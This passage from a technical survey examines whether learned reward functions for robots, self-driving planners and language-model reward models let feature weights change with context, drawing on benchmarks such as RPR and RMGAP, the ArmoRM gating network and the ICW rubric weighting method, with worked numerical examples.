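How much this matters depends on the optimiser. Suppose the learned feature leaves clearance with a weight of 0.2 when the stove is off. In the earlier model of routes past the stove, a robot with capability k = 1 then has a regret of 0.01, but a robot with k = 100 has a regret of 1, which is all the true reward it could have earned. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues measured only how often the learned reward ranked pairs of states correctly. They didn't let a robot search for the highest-scoring state, so their experiments don't show whether a reward that ranks four in five pairs correctly is good enough to optimise.

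One possible fix is to ask more questions about the contexts that matter most, including when the stove is off. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues propose choosing questions actively, or collecting many answers within a single important context. Both methods require someone to know which contexts are important.

The method also needs features that people can understand, since a participant can't judge whether the robot respects a feature that has no plain name. Language models might help supply them. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2025) describes ALGAE, which uses a language model to propose features that would explain a person's demonstrations and a standard algorithm to weight them. ALGAE can also detect that a feature is missing and define it without human help. Its features could be the starting point for calibration, but finding the right features doesn't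 by itself make their weights depend on context.

### Driving rewards that change with the situation

Designers of self-driving cars met the same problem in a different form. A planner generates many possible manoeuvres and picks the one with the highest reward, which combines features such as speed, acceleration and distance from other cars. *Driving with Style* (2019) describes a planner that uses a single reward function for all its driving. It learns the features' weights from human drivers through inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would explain their behaviour.

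A common version assumes that the probability of a trajectory is proportional to exp(R), where R is the trajectory's reward. This extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to many, and training adjusts the weights to make the human trajectories as probable as possible. If the weights are the same in all traffic, the method has the same difficulty as the fixed-weight stove model. A gap that is comfortable in a traffic jam may be dangerous on a fast road, but the method learns a single weight on distance for both.

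Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Style Encoder*, trained a neural network to predict a new reward function for the next few planning cycles. Its inputs are the features and actions of the manoeuvres the planner is evaluating, which carry information about the situation. For example, if every manoeuvre brings the car close to another vehicle, the road is probably crowded. The resulting driving style was better than that of a system that clusters situations and learns one linear reward for each, and about as good as that of linear rewards with advance knowledge of the situation.

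The second comparison is more informative. It suggests that the network could identify the relevant part of the situation without anyone labeling it. It also suggests that linear rewards are adequate within a situation once the weights are right, since the network didn't outperform them.

However, the network learns the effect of the situation and the drivers' preferences from the same human driving, and it combines them in a single reward function. Suppose a passenger agrees with those drivers about when distance matters but wants a gentler ride. With calibrated features, a few comparisons could change the weight on comfort without changing anything else. The driving network has no separate preferences to adjust. But its training data are recordings of people driving, which are easier to collect than answers to hundreds of questions about single features.

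Fixed weights remain common in this field. *HAD-Gen* (2025), a method for simulating realistic traffic, defines the reward as a weighted sum of features and learns the weights by inverse reinforcement learning. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes another approach, which learns a separate reward function for each scenario. Like the separate models that Ghosal and colleagues analysed, these functions can't easily draw on what was learned in other scenarios, so the ones for rare scenarios are likely to be the least accurate.

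*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that most studies that train driving systems by reinforcement learning also add up several weighted rewards. It finds that better weights alone often bring little improvement, because the system may still favour whichever reward has the largest numbers. The survey describes a shift towards rewards that adapt. Reward machines, for example, change the reward according to the context of the task. Another method, CaRL, mainly rewards the car for completing its route, and either ends the drive after an infraction or multiplies the reward by a penalty. Multiplication makes the reward lost to an infraction depend on how much the car would otherwise have earned, which a sum with fixed weights can't do.

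*Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) describes another way to keep preferences and context separate, in a system for indoor robots. The robot stores users' preferences as rules. A translation module combines these rules with information about the current context to set a numerical priority for each objective. The priorities steer a policy trained beforehand, so the robot can change its behaviour without further training. (Gating networks do something similar for language models, using the prompt to set the weights of several reward scores.) The paper reports that the system captured what users intended and produced consistent priorities in a user study and in tests of its components. The researchers also ran the system on real robots in several indoor environments. The experiments with calibrated features did not include such tests.

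## Do language-model reward models take context into account?

Most reward models for chatbots are neural networks that read the whole prompt, so the algebra that rules out preference reversals for a fixed-weight reward doesn't apply to them. They could give caution more weight when a child asks about paracetamol than when a doctor does, but whether they do has to be tested.

Ordinary benchmarks measure how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) points out that they mostly define "better" by general standards such as correctness and helpfulness. A model that applied the same standards to every user could do well on them, so a high score doesn't show that a model takes context into account.

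A score that changes with the prompt doesn't show that the feature weights change either, because a change that affects every answer equally cancels when answers are compared. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) show in *Poolwise* that this shared part can still be useful. They used six reward models to select the top 30% of a pool of answers to many different prompts. When they subtracted each prompt's average score on a separate set of answers, which left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, the average helpfulness of the selected answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 scale. It also fell for two recent Claude models that acted as judges. A reward model can therefore respond usefully to the prompt while weighing features identically for every user. To test whether the weights change, researchers have to keep the two answers the same, change the context and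 see whether the ranking changes.

### Two sources of error

To deal with ambiguous prompts, Pitis and colleagues proposed in 2024 to judge answers in two steps, first choosing a context and then deciding which answer is better in that context. They also derived an upper bound on the reward model's error, with one part for each step.

Let x be the prompt and z a possible context, such as the user being a doctor. Let p(z) be the probability of that context given the prompt, and let Δ(z) be the true difference in value between two answers in that context. The true difference for the prompt as a whole is the average, Σ p(z)·Δ(z). The model has its own estimates of both quantities, p̂(z) and Δ̂(z). Adding and subtracting Σ p(z)·Δ̂(z) gives

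true difference − estimated difference = Σ p(z)·[Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)] + Σ Δ̂(z)·[p(z) − p̂(z)].

The size of a sum can't exceed the sum of the sizes, so

|error| ≤ Σ p(z)·|Δ(z) − Δ̂(z)| + Σ |Δ̂(z)|·|p(z) − p̂(z)|.

The first part is the prediction error, which measures how badly the model judges the answers when it is given the context. The second is the inference error, which measures how badly it infers the context. Wrong inferences matter most when the model rates one answer much higher than the other.

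As an invented example, suppose 20% of the people who ask about paracetamol are doctors and the rest are worried parents. A bare figure is better than a figure with warnings by 2 for doctors and worse by 3 for parents, so the average difference is −2. The model estimates these differences as 1.5 and −2.5, which is nearly right, but it assumes that half the users are doctors. Its average is therefore −0.5, an error of 1.5. The prediction part of the bound is 0.5 and the inference part is 1.2, so most of the error comes from misjudging who is asking.

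The amount of detail in a context affects whether error comes from inferring the context or from predicting the preference. With no context, there is nothing to infer, so all the error is in the prediction. If the context states which answer is preferred, the prediction is trivial, but finding the right context is as hard as writing the answer. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the error shifts smoothly from prediction to inference as contexts become more detailed. They also suspect that a prompt has fewer plausible contexts than plausible answers, so annotators might use their time better by describing contexts than by ranking ambiguous pairs.

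The bound assumes that the right score for an ambiguous prompt is the average value over its contexts. Standard training on comparisons combines the contexts by Borda count instead, so the bound describes a two-step system better than an ordinary reward model.

### Preferences that reverse

Pitis and colleagues created the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) data to measure how well models judge answers when the context is known. GPT-4 Turbo wrote more than 20,000 paired examples in which every preference reverses under a different context. One prompt asks for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The answer that discusses nutrition and history is better for a student finishing a nutrition project, while the answer that discusses sales and the restaurant industry is better for a student entering a business competition.

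The contexts come in two versions. A criterion is a short sentence that names what matters, while a scenario describes the user's situation, from which the model must infer what matters. A model that ignores the context should score about 50%. In a check of 100 examples, people agreed with the labels 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

The table shows the accuracy of several models when they were given the context. The last column is for Multifaceted Bench, a data set from another research group in which the context is developers' instructions to the chatbot.

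| Model | Criteria | Scenarios | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 67.9% | 63.4% | 56.6% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |

Every model scored close to 50% on the RPR data without the context, so the models made some use of the context when they had it. They did worse when they had to work out what mattered from a scenario than when the context stated it directly.

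The last row shows Mistral RM after further training on about 34,000 examples from the RPR training data and a general preference data set. Its RPR scores are near-perfect partly because it was trained on examples from the same generator as the test examples. The gain of about 11 percentage points on Multifaceted Bench is better evidence that it learned to use context more generally.

The models responded much less to instructions that contradicted their usual standards. In one test, models were told in the context that the user wanted examples of bad answers, so poor answers should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would disagree with most of the original labels. On one data set, the 8B version of Llama 3 Instruct still agreed with the labels 87% of the time, compared with 31% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29% for the fine-tuned model. On ordinary chatbot conversations, the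 fine-tuned model agreed with the labels 52% of the time, so even reversal training hadn't made it follow the instruction reliably.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) found a similar weakness with more ordinary criteria. It first recorded which answer each model preferred without a criterion. When the stated criterion called for the other answer, accuracy was an average of 26% lower for GPT-4o-mini and 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are 2024 models, so newer ones may do better.

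### Inferring the context from past choices

Real preference data rarely state the context. Pitis and colleagues took 1,000 real choices from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LM Arena, and asked GPT-4 to guess a context from the prompt and the two answers. This barely helped the fine-tuned reward model, whose accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had chosen, accuracy rose to 90.9%. The second figure is inflated, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can give it away. Still, the small gain from the honest guess suggests that identifying the context is the harder step. (Some newer systems instead generate a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, for each prompt.)

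A user's earlier choices may be a better guide. The researchers generated five user profiles and had GPT-4 Turbo choose between answers as each user would. They then asked it to infer each user's profile from a few of these choices. The fine-tuned reward model used the inferred profile to predict the user's choices on new prompts.

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
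| Profile inferred from 2 choices | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 choices | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 choices | 76.2% |
| Original profile | 80.3% |

Pitis and colleagues report that profiles inferred from 16 to 32 choices gave most of the improvement that the original profiles did. With 32 choices, the figure was about 85%. Accuracy rose from 31% to 76% for one user whose tastes conflicted with the model's defaults, but only from 53% to 61% for another. GPT-4 Turbo both made the choices and inferred the profiles, and real people are likely to be less consistent and harder to summarise.

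Another approach skips the written profile and gives the model the past choices directly. The model adapts to them without retraining, which is called in-context learning. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simple case in which the features are known and each person has their own weights, θ. Their model is a single simplified layer of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It summarises a person's choices by the average

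m = average of z·φ,

where φ is the difference in features between the two answers, and z is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the person chose. To estimate θ, the layer multiplies m by a matrix that stays fixed after training.

This causes a systematic error. As the number of choices grows, m approaches the average of tanh(φ·θ/2)·φ, and tanh flattens out as its input grows. If there is one feature and φ is always +1 or −1, weights of 1, 2 and 4 give m = 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A multiplier that correctly converts 0.46 into 1 converts 0.96 into about 2.1 instead of 4. Sun and colleagues prove that in some populations the trained layer will mispredict some people's choices no matter how many examples it receives.

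They conclude that even expressive transformers cannot adapt to new people from choices alone, but their proof covers only the simplified layer. The choices do contain the necessary information if a person follows the Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights, because ordinary logistic regression can then recover those weights from enough varied comparisons. The simplified layer fails because it can apply only one fixed linear rule to the average.

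They propose recording how long people take to answer. In a standard model of decision-making, the average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to the strength of the preference, so the distortion disappears. In a simulation with people unlike those in the training data, response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, from 69.4% to 87.5%. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, response times raised its accuracy for new people from 63.1% to 70.5% when it had 16 earlier choices. The researchers supplied the features as numbers, so these experiments don't show how well a reward model would adapt when it has to judge text.

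To test whether a reward model uses the past choices at all, *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) reverses the choices in the examples and leaves the prompts and answers unchanged. A model that relies on the choices should change its prediction when the reversed choices imply the opposite preference for a new pair.

### How much of the score ignores the prompt?

A reward model trained on ordinary preference data can learn to neglect the prompt. Each pair of answers typically appears with only one prompt, so the model can learn to predict which answer is preferred without using the prompt.

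*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the prompts with others from the same data set. With the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B, the differences between the two answers' scores remained centred on their original values. The test is crude because a random swap usually leaves both answers off topic and neither clearly right, but it shows that the answers alone accounted for much of the difference in scores.

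Mao and colleagues divide the score into a prompt-free reward, which depends only on the answer, and a prompt-related reward, which is the rest. The prompt-free reward doesn't cancel when two answers are compared, so it favours the same answer whoever is asking.

To separate the two parts for a given pair of answers, let D(x) be the difference between their scores with prompt x. The prompt-free difference is the number m for which

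average over prompts of σ[D(x) − m] = 1/2,

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley–Terry probability. After subtracting m, the model has no overall preference between the answers until it knows the prompt. The average falls steadily as m rises, so a computer can find m by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Prompts that are more likely to have produced the two answers count for more in the average.

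Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the first answer's score minus the second's is 3 under the first prompt and 1 under the second. The prompt-free difference m is the mean, 2, so the prompt-related differences are 1 and −1. The second prompt shifts the scores toward the second answer, but by less than m, so the first answer scores higher under both prompts. If the score differences were 3 and −1, m would be 1 and the prompt-related differences would be 2 and −2, so the second prompt would reverse the ranking.

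The paper uses this measurement during training. At each step, the reward model learns from pairs in which the preferred answer's prompt-free reward is little or no higher than the other answer's, and the remaining pairs go back into the pool for later. Training this way on a large public data set raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a general benchmark, from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama 3 and from 66% to 75% for one based on Mistral.

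In another experiment, the researchers added examples whose prompts also asked for the longest or shortest possible answer to a data set. They reversed the labels in these examples, so the answer people had originally rejected became the correct one. With ordinary training, a small reward model developed a strong prompt-free preference for the originally rejected answers. Its RewardBench accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original examples. The new method raised accuracy to 51.6%.

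Reversals in the training data therefore don't guarantee that a reward model will learn to use the context. Pitis and colleagues may have had more success because they started with a larger model that was already trained to score answers, and their data gave each pair of answers both labels. The recovery under the new method also doesn't show that the model had learned to follow the length instructions, because the method gave priority to the original examples and RewardBench measures general accuracy.

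Some prompt-free reward is also justified, since a garbled answer is worse whatever the prompt. The true reward may not be a sum of a prompt-free part and a prompt-related part. Mao and colleagues acknowledge this, so they don't use the prompt-related part as a score on its own.

### Four answers for four kinds of user

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether newer reward models can match answers to different preferences. It starts with 1,097 tasks in conversation, writing, reasoning and safety. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A model then wrote a prompt to suit each answer, so the best of the four answers is different for each prompt. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one suits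 a safety workshop for teenagers.

Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of every prompt. A feature's weight should change with the user's purpose but not with the wording of the request, so the ranking should be the same for all three versions. They tested 24 models, including these:

| Model | Correct in pairs | Picks the best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
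| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four answers together | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers together | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each answer separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

Random guessing would pick the best of four answers 25% of the time, so these models responded to the stated preferences. But even the best model was wrong about half the time. Size alone didn't solve the problem, since a specialised reward model with 8 billion parameters did about as well as a general model with 235 billion. The general models were also very sensitive to wording when they ranked all four answers together. The consistency measure is strict, because it counts any change in the ranking as an inconsistency, even if two unsuitable answers swap places.

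These scores are lower than many of the 2024 scores on the RPR data, but that doesn't mean reward models have got worse. Pitis and colleagues designed their examples so that the right answer would be clear given the context. In RMGAP, the answers differ mainly in style, and each prompt is meant to fit only one of four answers. Language models wrote and checked the material, and people inspected a random fifth of it. The main results include no human score, so it isn't clear how many of the errors come from ambiguous examples. The largest models tested date from 2025, and stronger ones have since appeared.

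### Why an average effect can hide a changing weight

Accuracy figures don't show which features a reward model values. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, estimate this with regression. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data set of paired conversations, for 19 yes-or-no features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence. They then fitted the reward model's score for each text to

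r = α + β1·t1 + β2·t2 + … + ε,

where each t is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is the remaining error. The number α is different for each pair and absorbs whatever the two texts share, including the prompt. Each β is therefore the average difference in score between a text with the feature and one without it, with the other features held constant. For harmlessness, β was −0.85 before the reward model trained on this data set and 2.09 afterwards. For eloquence, it fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

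The formula gives each feature one coefficient, β, and has no term for the interaction between feature and context. Suppose one reward model adds 4 points for caution when a child asks and none when a doctor does, while another adds 2 points for everyone. If children and doctors each account for half the relevant pairs, β is 2 for both models, even though only the first adapts to the user. If a model adds 3 points for brevity in casual chat and subtracts 3 in requests for essays, β can be zero, which makes brevity appear not to matter.

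The estimate also depends on the mix of contexts in the data. Only pairs in which one text has the feature and the other lacks it provide information about β, so contexts with few such pairs have little influence on the estimate. To detect a changing weight, an engineer would have to estimate β separately for each context or add a term that multiplies the feature by the context, like heat times clearance in the stove example. Both methods require somebody to label the contexts first.

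In the same study, the reward model scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had chosen in 26% of pairs. Revel and colleagues think noisy or ambiguous comparisons partly explain this, because GPT-4 detected no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the two answers in 73% of pairs. Hidden context could also contribute, because HH-RLHF mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and an answer rejected on one criterion might be better on the other.

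### From ranking pairs to choosing answers

Most of these experiments measure how often a reward model ranks a fixed set of answers correctly. High accuracy, like low average error, doesn't guarantee good results once a system searches for the highest score. Suppose a reward model adjusts correctly to the context for 99 answers in 100 but gives the remaining one a very high score in every context. About 2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the model could rank about 98% of pairs correctly. But if a system generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest score, it will pick one of these misscored answers about 63% of the time.

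Mao and colleagues tested this kind of selection. When their reward model chose the best of 32 answers, the chatbot's win rate on a benchmark of general quality, adjusted for answer length, was 44.7%, compared with 35.8% when an ordinary reward model chose. But that result doesn't show whether the chosen answers suited different users. Zhou and Li note that they didn't check whether reward models that do well on RMGAP also produce better chatbots.

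Real contexts may be harder to interpret than synthetic ones. On the RPR data, GPT-4 Turbo was 90% accurate with explicit criteria, but only 75% accurate with scenarios and 74% with user profiles, even though GPT-4 Turbo had itself chosen the answers to match those profiles. Ordinary prompts often contain less information about the user than a profile does, and their clues can conflict. For example, a doctor who asks about paracetamol may also be a frightened parent whose child has just swallowed some.

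Users also mention facts and preferences that shouldn't affect the answer. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots rather than reward models, keeps a user's preference and request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide the answer in only one of two cases. A reward model that followed every stated preference could do well on RPR and RMGAP but would misjudge half of these cases.

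## Can the weights be set separately for each prompt?

A neural reward model may adjust its weights to the prompt, but nobody can read those weights off the network. Two kinds of design make the adjustment explicit. In one, a small network takes the prompt as input and sets the weights of several named scores, such as helpfulness and safety. In the other, each prompt gets its own list of criteria, often with its own weights. Both make a feature's weight depend on the prompt, so they can represent a preference reversal if the prompt reveals the context.

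### A gating network over named scores

ArmoRM, the reward model introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), is an early example of the first design. Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed it so that safety could count heavily when a prompt might provoke an unsafe answer and hardly at all when a student wants help with algebra.

They built ArmoRM in four steps:

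1. They took a reward model with 8 billion parameters that was already trained on comparisons, and froze it.
2. They added a linear layer that predicts 19 separate ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, correctness, complexity and safety. The ratings came from eight data sets, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
3. They subtracted a length penalty from each score, because most of the scores rose with verbosity. The adjusted score is rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ·(verbosity), with λᵢ chosen so that rᵢ′ no longer correlates with verbosity across a reference data set.
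4. They froze everything so far and trained a gating network on comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model.

The gating network receives only the prompt. It produces a raw number aᵢ for each score, and a softmax function turns these numbers into weights that are positive and add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / [exp(a₁) + exp(a₂) + … + exp(aₙ)].

The reward is the weighted sum g₁r₁′ + g₂r₂′ + … + gₙrₙ′.

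Suppose answers are scored on precision, caution and clarity. A paediatrician and a child both ask how much paracetamol is too much. An answer that gives only the figure gets 0.9 for precision, 0.2 for caution and 0.8 for clarity. A careful answer that tells the reader to fetch an adult gets 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6.

| Who is asking | Raw outputs of the gate | Weights | Brief answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
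| Paediatrician | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Child | 0, 2, 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The gate reverses the ranking. If the developers had used the average of the two sets of weights for everyone, the brief answer would have scored higher both times, 0.61 to 0.60.

Calibrated features separate the effect of context from a person's priorities, but ArmoRM's gate learns both together from pooled comparisons. If a user values caution more than the people who made those comparisons did, ArmoRM has no separate setting for that priority.

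On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it was built on. It did much better on reasoning (97.3 versus 86.4) and slightly worse on ordinary chat (96.9 versus 99.4). Wang and colleagues didn't compare the gate with a fixed set of weights, so the improvement could also come from the ratings, the length penalty or the choice of comparison data.

### What the gate cannot express

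If one answer has a higher adjusted score than another on every item, it gets the higher reward whatever the weights are. The gate can reverse a ranking only when each answer scores higher than the other on at least one item. Suppose two careful answers to the child are equal on precision, caution and clarity, but only one uses words that a nine-year-old knows. With no score for vocabulary, both get the same reward.

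A gate that sets the weights with a softmax can't make any of them negative. A specialist may want a complex answer and a beginner a simple one. If two answers differ only in complexity, the more complex one scores higher for both users, because the gate can shrink the weight on complexity but can't change its sign. Developers could fix this by adding simplicity, defined as 1 minus complexity, as another score. Weights of 0.1 on complexity and 0.3 on simplicity would then rank answers the same way as a weight of −0.2 on complexity.

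The length penalty has a different problem. For any prompt, the total penalty per unit of verbosity is

g₁λ₁ + g₂λ₂ + … + gₙλₙ,

and the λs are the same for every prompt. Suppose they are 0.4 for precision, 0.6 for caution and 0.1 for clarity. The total penalty is then 0.34 for the paediatrician and 0.46 for the child. Nobody decided that children should get shorter answers. The penalty rose only because the gate moved weight to caution. And if one paediatrician wants a single line and another wants a full explanation, with the same priorities otherwise, both get a penalty of 0.34. The λs also remove the correlation with verbosity only on average, so an adjusted score may still favour long answers to some kinds of prompt and short answers to others.

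These limits are less strict in practice, because the layer that predicts the scores uses the prompt as well as the answer. For example, a score for following instructions can be higher for a short answer when the user asks for one line. But that part of the adjustment happens inside the scores, so you can't see it by looking at the weights.

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses the same kind of gate as ArmoRM but predicts several quantiles of each attribute's score instead of a single value. The gate takes a weighted average of the attributes at each quantile. The resulting model scores 91.2 on RewardBench, up from ArmoRM's 90.8 (both figures leave out one category that the earlier 89.0 includes). The averaging can hide conflict between attributes. If one attribute is certain to score 0 and another is certain to score 1, equal weights give 0.5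 at every quantile.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, average the scores instead of using a gate. They point out that ratings of separate attributes are harder to collect than comparisons, so models trained on them are often weak. In one test, they used such a model together with a separately trained Bradley–Terry model to pick the best of many answers, and the pair did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone. Training both on a shared network solved the problem in their experiments. Weak scores would also limit a gate, because it can only move weight between the scores it is given.

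### A rubric for each prompt

A rubric written for one prompt can include criteria that matter only for that prompt, such as "uses words a nine-year-old knows" or "answers in one line", rather than being limited to a fixed list. A language model, called the verifier, checks whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria the answer meets. Choosing the criteria already sets some weights, since any criterion left out has a weight of zero.

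Many systems give the remaining criteria equal weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of how this can fail. In one, the prompt asks for the capital of France. One answer names Paris, while another names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing. With equal weights, the wrong answer scores higher because it meets more criteria. In another example, three overlapping criteria all reward the same recommendation, so an answer that makes that recommendation outscores a more informative one.

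Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW) works out the weights from pairwise judgements of importance. A language model receives the prompt, the whole rubric and two of the criteria, but not the answers, and picks which criterion should carry more weight, or neither. Because the order of the options can affect the model's choice, ICW presents each pair in both orders and counts one criterion as more important only if the model picks it both times.

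ICW records the results in a matrix. If criterion i is more important than criterion j, the entry for i against j is a fixed ratio α and the entry for j against i is 1/α. If neither is more important, or the replies disagree, both entries are 1. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol a six-year-old can have, and the rubric requires the correct limit, a warning that other medicines may also contain paracetamol, and a clear layout. The model ranks them in that order, and α is 3:

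| | Limit | Warning | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Warning** | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Layout** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

If every entry were exactly the ratio of two weights, multiplying the matrix A by the list of weights w would give back the same list multiplied by the number of criteria, K. Real judgements rarely fit so neatly. ICW therefore uses the principal eigenvector, the list of positive weights for which

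A·w = λ·w,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. With three criteria, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of its row. The cube roots of 9, 1 and 1/9 are 2.08, 1 and 0.48, which give weights of 0.58, 0.28 and 0.14. An answer with the correct limit and nothing else scores 0.58. An answer with the wrong limit, a warning and a clear layout scores 0.42, although it would have won by 0.67 to 0.33 with equal weights.

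### The consistency check

The eigenvalue λ equals K if the judgements are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. ICW calculates

consistency index = (λ − K) / (K − 1)

and divides it by the average index of random matrices of the same size. The result is the consistency ratio. In the example, λ is 3.14 and the index is 0.068. The usual random average for three criteria is 0.58, so the ratio is 0.12.

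This ratio isn't zero even though the ranking makes sense. The limit is three times as important as the warning, and the warning is three times as important as the layout, so the limit should be nine times as important as the layout, but the matrix can record only a 3. Yang and colleagues prove that the eigenvector still puts the criteria in the right order whenever the judgements don't contradict one another. A contradiction gives a much higher ratio. If the model had ranked the limit above the warning, the warning above the layout and the layout above the limit, the ratio would be 1.15 and all three weights would be equal.

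When the ratio is above a chosen threshold, the model is shown its earlier judgements and reasons and judges every pair again. ICW keeps the new matrix only if its ratio is lower. This rule can penalise a sensible ranking, because with three criteria in a strict order, the only way to lower the ratio is to call at least one pair equal. If the threshold is below 0.12, a second round could therefore replace three levels of importance with two, but never with a better set of three.

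Using a single value of α is a more serious limitation. In the example, α = 2 would give weights of 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, and the answer with the wrong limit would score higher, 0.51 to 0.49. One essential criterion outweighs several equally minor ones combined only if α is larger than the number of minor ones. ICW also uses the same α whether a criterion is slightly or vastly more important than another, so its weights can't reflect that a wrong dose is far worse than an untidy layout.

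### How much do better weights help?

Yang and colleagues tested ICW on six benchmarks that require picking the better of two answers. Every method used the same criteria and the same verifier's decisions, so only the weights differed. The table gives accuracy on three of the benchmarks and the average over all six.

| How the weights are set | RubricBench | JudgeBench | Precise-IF | Average of six |
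|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 77.1% | 76.2% | 72.0% | 73.0% |
| A model assigns numbers once | 77.8% | 77.0% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| A model assigns numbers repeatedly, averaged (RACE-SC) | 78.0% | 76.8% | 75.6% | 74.5% |
| Lower weights for overlapping criteria (RRD-WU) | 78.0% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
| ICW | 79.5% | 78.3% | 76.2% | 75.7% |

The paper's headline improvement of 5.79% is relative and corresponds to about 4 percentage points on Precise-IF. The average gain over equal weights is 2.6 points. RRD-WU achieves nearly two thirds of that gain without assessing importance, so much of the benefit may come from not counting the same quality several times. Yang and colleagues chose α and the threshold separately for each benchmark, which may slightly inflate ICW's results, although they report that accuracy was stable for any α of 2 or more.

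They then used the scores as rewards to train three small language models on real users' prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers. The figures below are adjusted for answer length.

| Model | Before training | Equal weights | RACE-SC | RRD-WU | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 20.4% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 36.2% | 36.5% | 37.7% |
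| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 45.1% | 45.8% | 46.4% |

ICW improved the smallest model by 6.8 percentage points over its starting point (40.87% in relative terms), compared with 2.4 points (14.12%) for equal weights. A modest difference in accuracy at ranking pairs therefore became a larger difference after training, as one would expect when an optimiser acts on the errors. But GPT-4.1 both set ICW's weights and judged the trained models, so part of the gain may reflect consistency between its weights and its judgments. Averaged numerical weights, which also came from GPT-4.1, produced most of the same gain on the smallest model.

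These benchmarks measure general quality, so they don't show whether ICW would shift weight from the figure to the warning when the user is a child rather than a doctor. Yang and colleagues also warn that the model may lack the knowledge needed to rate importance accurately in specialised fields such as healthcare.

### Numbers or an overall judgement?

Language models seem to be poor at assigning weights directly as numbers. Asking once improved average accuracy by only 0.2 points over equal weights and lowered it on two of the six benchmarks. Yang and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models rate text inconsistently and that one rating can influence the next. Averaging repeated attempts helped considerably, which suggests that much of the problem is noise. The way of asking also matters, since ICW's accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8%, slightly below equal weights,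 when its model compared all the pairs in a single reply instead of one at a time.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, trained three language models with rubrics weighted either equally or by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's weights made little difference to the average scores over six benchmarks, which were 43.5 with equal weights and 43.3 with GPT-4o's weights for the smallest model, 58.0 and 58.6 for the next, and 65.5 and 66.4 for the largest.

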